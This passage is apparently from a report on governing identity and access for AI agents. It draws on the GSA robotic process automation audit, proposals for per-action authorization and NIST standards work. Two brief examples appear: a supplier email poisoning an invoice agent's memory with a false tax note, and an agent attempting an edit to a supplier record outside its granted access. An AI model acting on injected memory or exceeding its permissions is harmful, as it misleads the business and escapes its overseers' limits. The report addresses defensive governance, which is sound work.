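The first control's failure matters for separation of duties because the policy counts parties. Suppose the company requires two agents to check each payment draft, and an engineer runs the same checking agent under two identities. The logs show two approvals, but both came from the same model and instructions, so they will tend to miss the same faults. The company should count copies of an agent as one party, just as it should count an administrator's two accounts as one person.

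SPIFFE reduces another risk of copying an agent, which is that an unauthorized copy could get a credential. Before issuing one, SPIFFE software checks details of the requesting program, such as its software image and the machine it runs on. Someone who copied the invoice agent's files to another computer shouldn't be able to get a credential there, but an unauthorized copy that matched all the registered details could.

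One account can also represent several actors in succession. If a supplier replaces the invoice agent's model overnight, the account stays the same but a different model makes the decisions. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to build a fingerprint of the model and software version into the identity, so that a changed model could no longer use that identity. This would be stronger than keeping the fingerprint in a register, but hard to do for a model on a supplier's servers, where the customer can't inspect the files.

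An access request is still useful for setting an outer limit on what an agent can do. Nobody can predict every step the invoice agent will take, but the finance systems manager can see that it never needs to edit bank details. The finance system can check the details of each action within that limit, such as whether a payment draft matches an open purchase order. Helper agents that last only a few minutes need to be approved as a class instead of individually.

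Recertification transfers badly to agents. A manager who confirms a clerk's access each year can reasonably assume that the clerk still does much the same job in much the same way, but an agent's behavior can change while its permissions stay the same. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, its behavior can change even when nobody edits its instructions, model or tools. For example, a supplier's email might leave a false note in the invoice agent's memory that the supplier's prices always exclude tax, and the agent could then use that note on every later invoice from the supplier.

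A yearly review of the permission list would miss this. Surapani and colleagues recommend withdrawing an agent's credentials in response to events such as corrupted memory, a changed prompt or model, and unusual call patterns. At each scheduled review, the company could also rerun the agent's original approval tests with its current memory loaded and compare the results.

Identity software can close an employee's account when they leave because the payroll department records the departure. Payroll has its own reason to record the date, since the company would otherwise keep paying the employee. An agent has no job contract or payroll entry, so its account stays open until somebody remembers to close it. If every agent's access has an end date, forgotten accounts close automatically.

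### What happened with software bots

Robotic process automation is the closest precedent with detailed evidence. It uses software bots that sign in to applications, copy data, fill in forms and send emails, much as an office worker would. A bot usually follows fixed steps, so it should be easier to govern than an agent.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, started using bots in 2018. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 that it had retired. GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) compares how the agency governed them with its own rules:

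| What GSA's rules required | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Monitoring to detect bots that used more data than authorized | GSA never developed it |
| Weekly log reviews by each bot's custodians, the people who ran it | Custodians never received access to the logs |
| A yearly review to approve each bot for continued use | GSA did not complete the reviews |
| Security plans that described bots' access to each system | None of the 16 plans met the rule, and 7 did not mention bots |
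| Notice within 14 days when someone no longer needed an account | For 55 of the 56 custodians of retired bots, GSA missed the 14-day limit for removing access |

Each bot had custodians responsible for it, but they couldn't read the logs they were supposed to review. A company could name an owner for every agent in its register and still have the same problem.

The access that GSA failed to remove when it retired bots belonged to people. For one retired bot that handled social security numbers, seven custodians kept their access for almost ten months. All 13 developers who had worked on the retired bots also kept theirs. Closing the accounts of departing staff would not have solved this, because the access should have ended when the bots were retired. A company that retires an agent therefore also has to remove any access that people held only because they built, owned or operated it.

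Staff and managers in the bot program told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. They may have been right, since reviewing 119 bots weekly comes to more than 6,000 reviews a year. But the custodians never had the logs, so GSA dropped the weekly reviews without having tried them. In February 2023, GSA published new rules without the monitoring, weekly reviews or yearly reviews. Involving a second person did not preserve these controls, because the Chief Information Security Officer approved the change. GSA's leaders later accepted the auditors' recommendations but did not entirely agree with the finding.

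This is one agency's experience, and the GSA Office of Inspector General found that the lingering access put data at risk but did not find that anyone had misused it. The audit also doesn't show that the controls would have failed if staff had carried them out. GSA had reasonable rules for predictable software and a fairly small number of bots, but it did not follow them. A thorough written policy is therefore weak evidence that a company with 200 agents will do better.

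### Service accounts and low-code tools

In *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021), GSA warned other agencies about giving bots accounts through processes designed for people. It described agencies that had done this and ended up assigning bots system or group accounts with excessive privileges. The US government's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* says that some teams couldn't get individual user accounts for their bots, or weren't authorized to. It adds that the information agencies record about human users may not include what a bot's account needs, such as the name of the bot's custodian.

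In those cases, a process designed for people did not work for bots, and teams fell back on shared accounts that hid which bot had done what. Organizations may be repeating the pattern with agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A form designed for agents, with fields for a sponsor, a blueprint and an end date, would at least remove one reason to use a shared account.

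Two offices built all of GSA's bots, so the audit can't show how well governance works when hundreds of people are building. Low-code platforms, which let people build software with little programming, are a closer precedent for who creates agents, because any employee with access can build an application. Copilot Studio is one of these platforms. But older low-code applications usually repeat the steps their builders chose, so even a good record with them wouldn't show whether the same controls would work for agents.

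A company can get better evidence from its own systems before it extends its existing process to agents. It could pick 50 service accounts and 50 low-code applications at random, then check whether each has an owner who still works there, had its last review on time, and uses all its access. If only 30 of the 50 service accounts have a current owner, the company-wide share is probably between 46% and 72%. A company with that result would need to fix its process before relying on it for agents.

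### Proposals for controlling each action

Several proposals would add a decision each time an agent acts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this "action control" to distinguish it from control over which data an agent can read. Aegis Labs (2026), in a response to NIST that promotes its own specification, goes further and proposes treating agents as a third class of actor, alongside people and service accounts, with a separate authorization model.

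Oswal and Cadeddu describe the most concrete design. They argue that controls for staff are designed for people who join, change roles and leave, whereas anyone who can call an API can create an agent. In their system, an agent requests authorization before each action, and a separate program refuses any action that the company's policy doesn't permit. If nobody has defined the action, the program also records the attempt so that an operator can decide whether to define it. The record includes the names of the fields in the request but not their contents, because nobody has yet decided which contents are safe to keep.

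Suppose the invoice agent finds a supplier's name misspelled and tries to correct the supplier's record. The system would refuse and add "edit supplier record" to a list for the operator. The company would learn that the agent attempts this, which it would not have learned from an access request. But if the operator alone then defines and permits the action, one person has granted new access in response to an error message. The company should send that decision to the access administrator and, because it changes what the agent can do, to the approver.

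The system also checks an off switch before every authorization, so disabling an agent takes effect at its next action, even if its credential hasn't expired.

With these checks, every action has to wait for a decision, and agents can't act at all if the checking program fails. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which runs most of the design in private pilots, and they report no measured results. The part that would scan a company's code and networks for unknown agents exists but is not yet in the running system, so for now the system can control only agents that connect to it.

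The system also still depends on separation of duties. It signs each decision and links it to the earlier ones, so a customer can check the record independently. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone with an earlier copy could detect the change but not prevent it. Giving the database and the keys to different people would make rewriting the history harder.

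Kurtz and Krawiecka call traditional identity management structurally inadequate for agents, but they blame the present gap on organizations' failure to apply to machines the discipline they already apply to people. Their proposed framework includes familiar controls, such as authorized creation, a named owner and periodic certification, as well as access that lasts only as long as a task. They give no results from companies that have used it. The largest loss they cite, $5.4 billion to $10 billion from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, is little evidence about AI agents because a faulty update to security software caused it.

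### What the standards work covers

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out the proposal in February, with comments due by 2 April. The project would cover identifying agents, controlling their access, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions and tracking the data they use.

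Their questions address some of the difficulties above, such as how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. They do not ask who may create an agent or whether its builder may approve it. The initial project also excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help with an agent that an employee brings in from an unknown supplier.

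In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says that a summary of the comments is available and that the center is taking further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) Galluzzo describes the planned project as a demonstration of identification, authentication and authorization, so creation and approval still don't appear to be among its main subjects.

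| Work | Signing in and access during use | Who may create or approve an agent | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identifies the program that is connecting | Not covered | In production use |
| OAuth | Gives limited access, but doesn't reliably trace a task through several agents | Not covered | In wide use, with extensions in progress |
| SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems | Not covered | Can create and remove accounts after someone has decided to | In use for other accounts |
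| NCCoE project | Main subject | Not among the concept paper's questions | Collecting comments |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | Proposed | Could be covered | No agent controls published |

SCIM could create the invoice agent's account in every system it needs and remove all of those accounts on the day the agent is retired. But it would do the same for an agent that one employee had built and approved alone. Guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency comes somewhat closer to controlling the creation of agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that it tells organizations to keep a register of trusted agents.

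NIST's overlays could go further than any of these. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts an agency's existing controls to a particular kind of system, for example by adding guidance or filling in values that a control leaves open. So far NIST has described only the purpose of the two overlays it proposes for agents.

AC-5 doesn't specify which duties to separate, so an overlay for agents could list them as creating an agent, granting its access and approving it for use. The overlay could also state that issuing an agent identity counts as setting up a system account, which the current controls leave unclear. A company that already follows NIST's controls can add both statements to its own policy now.
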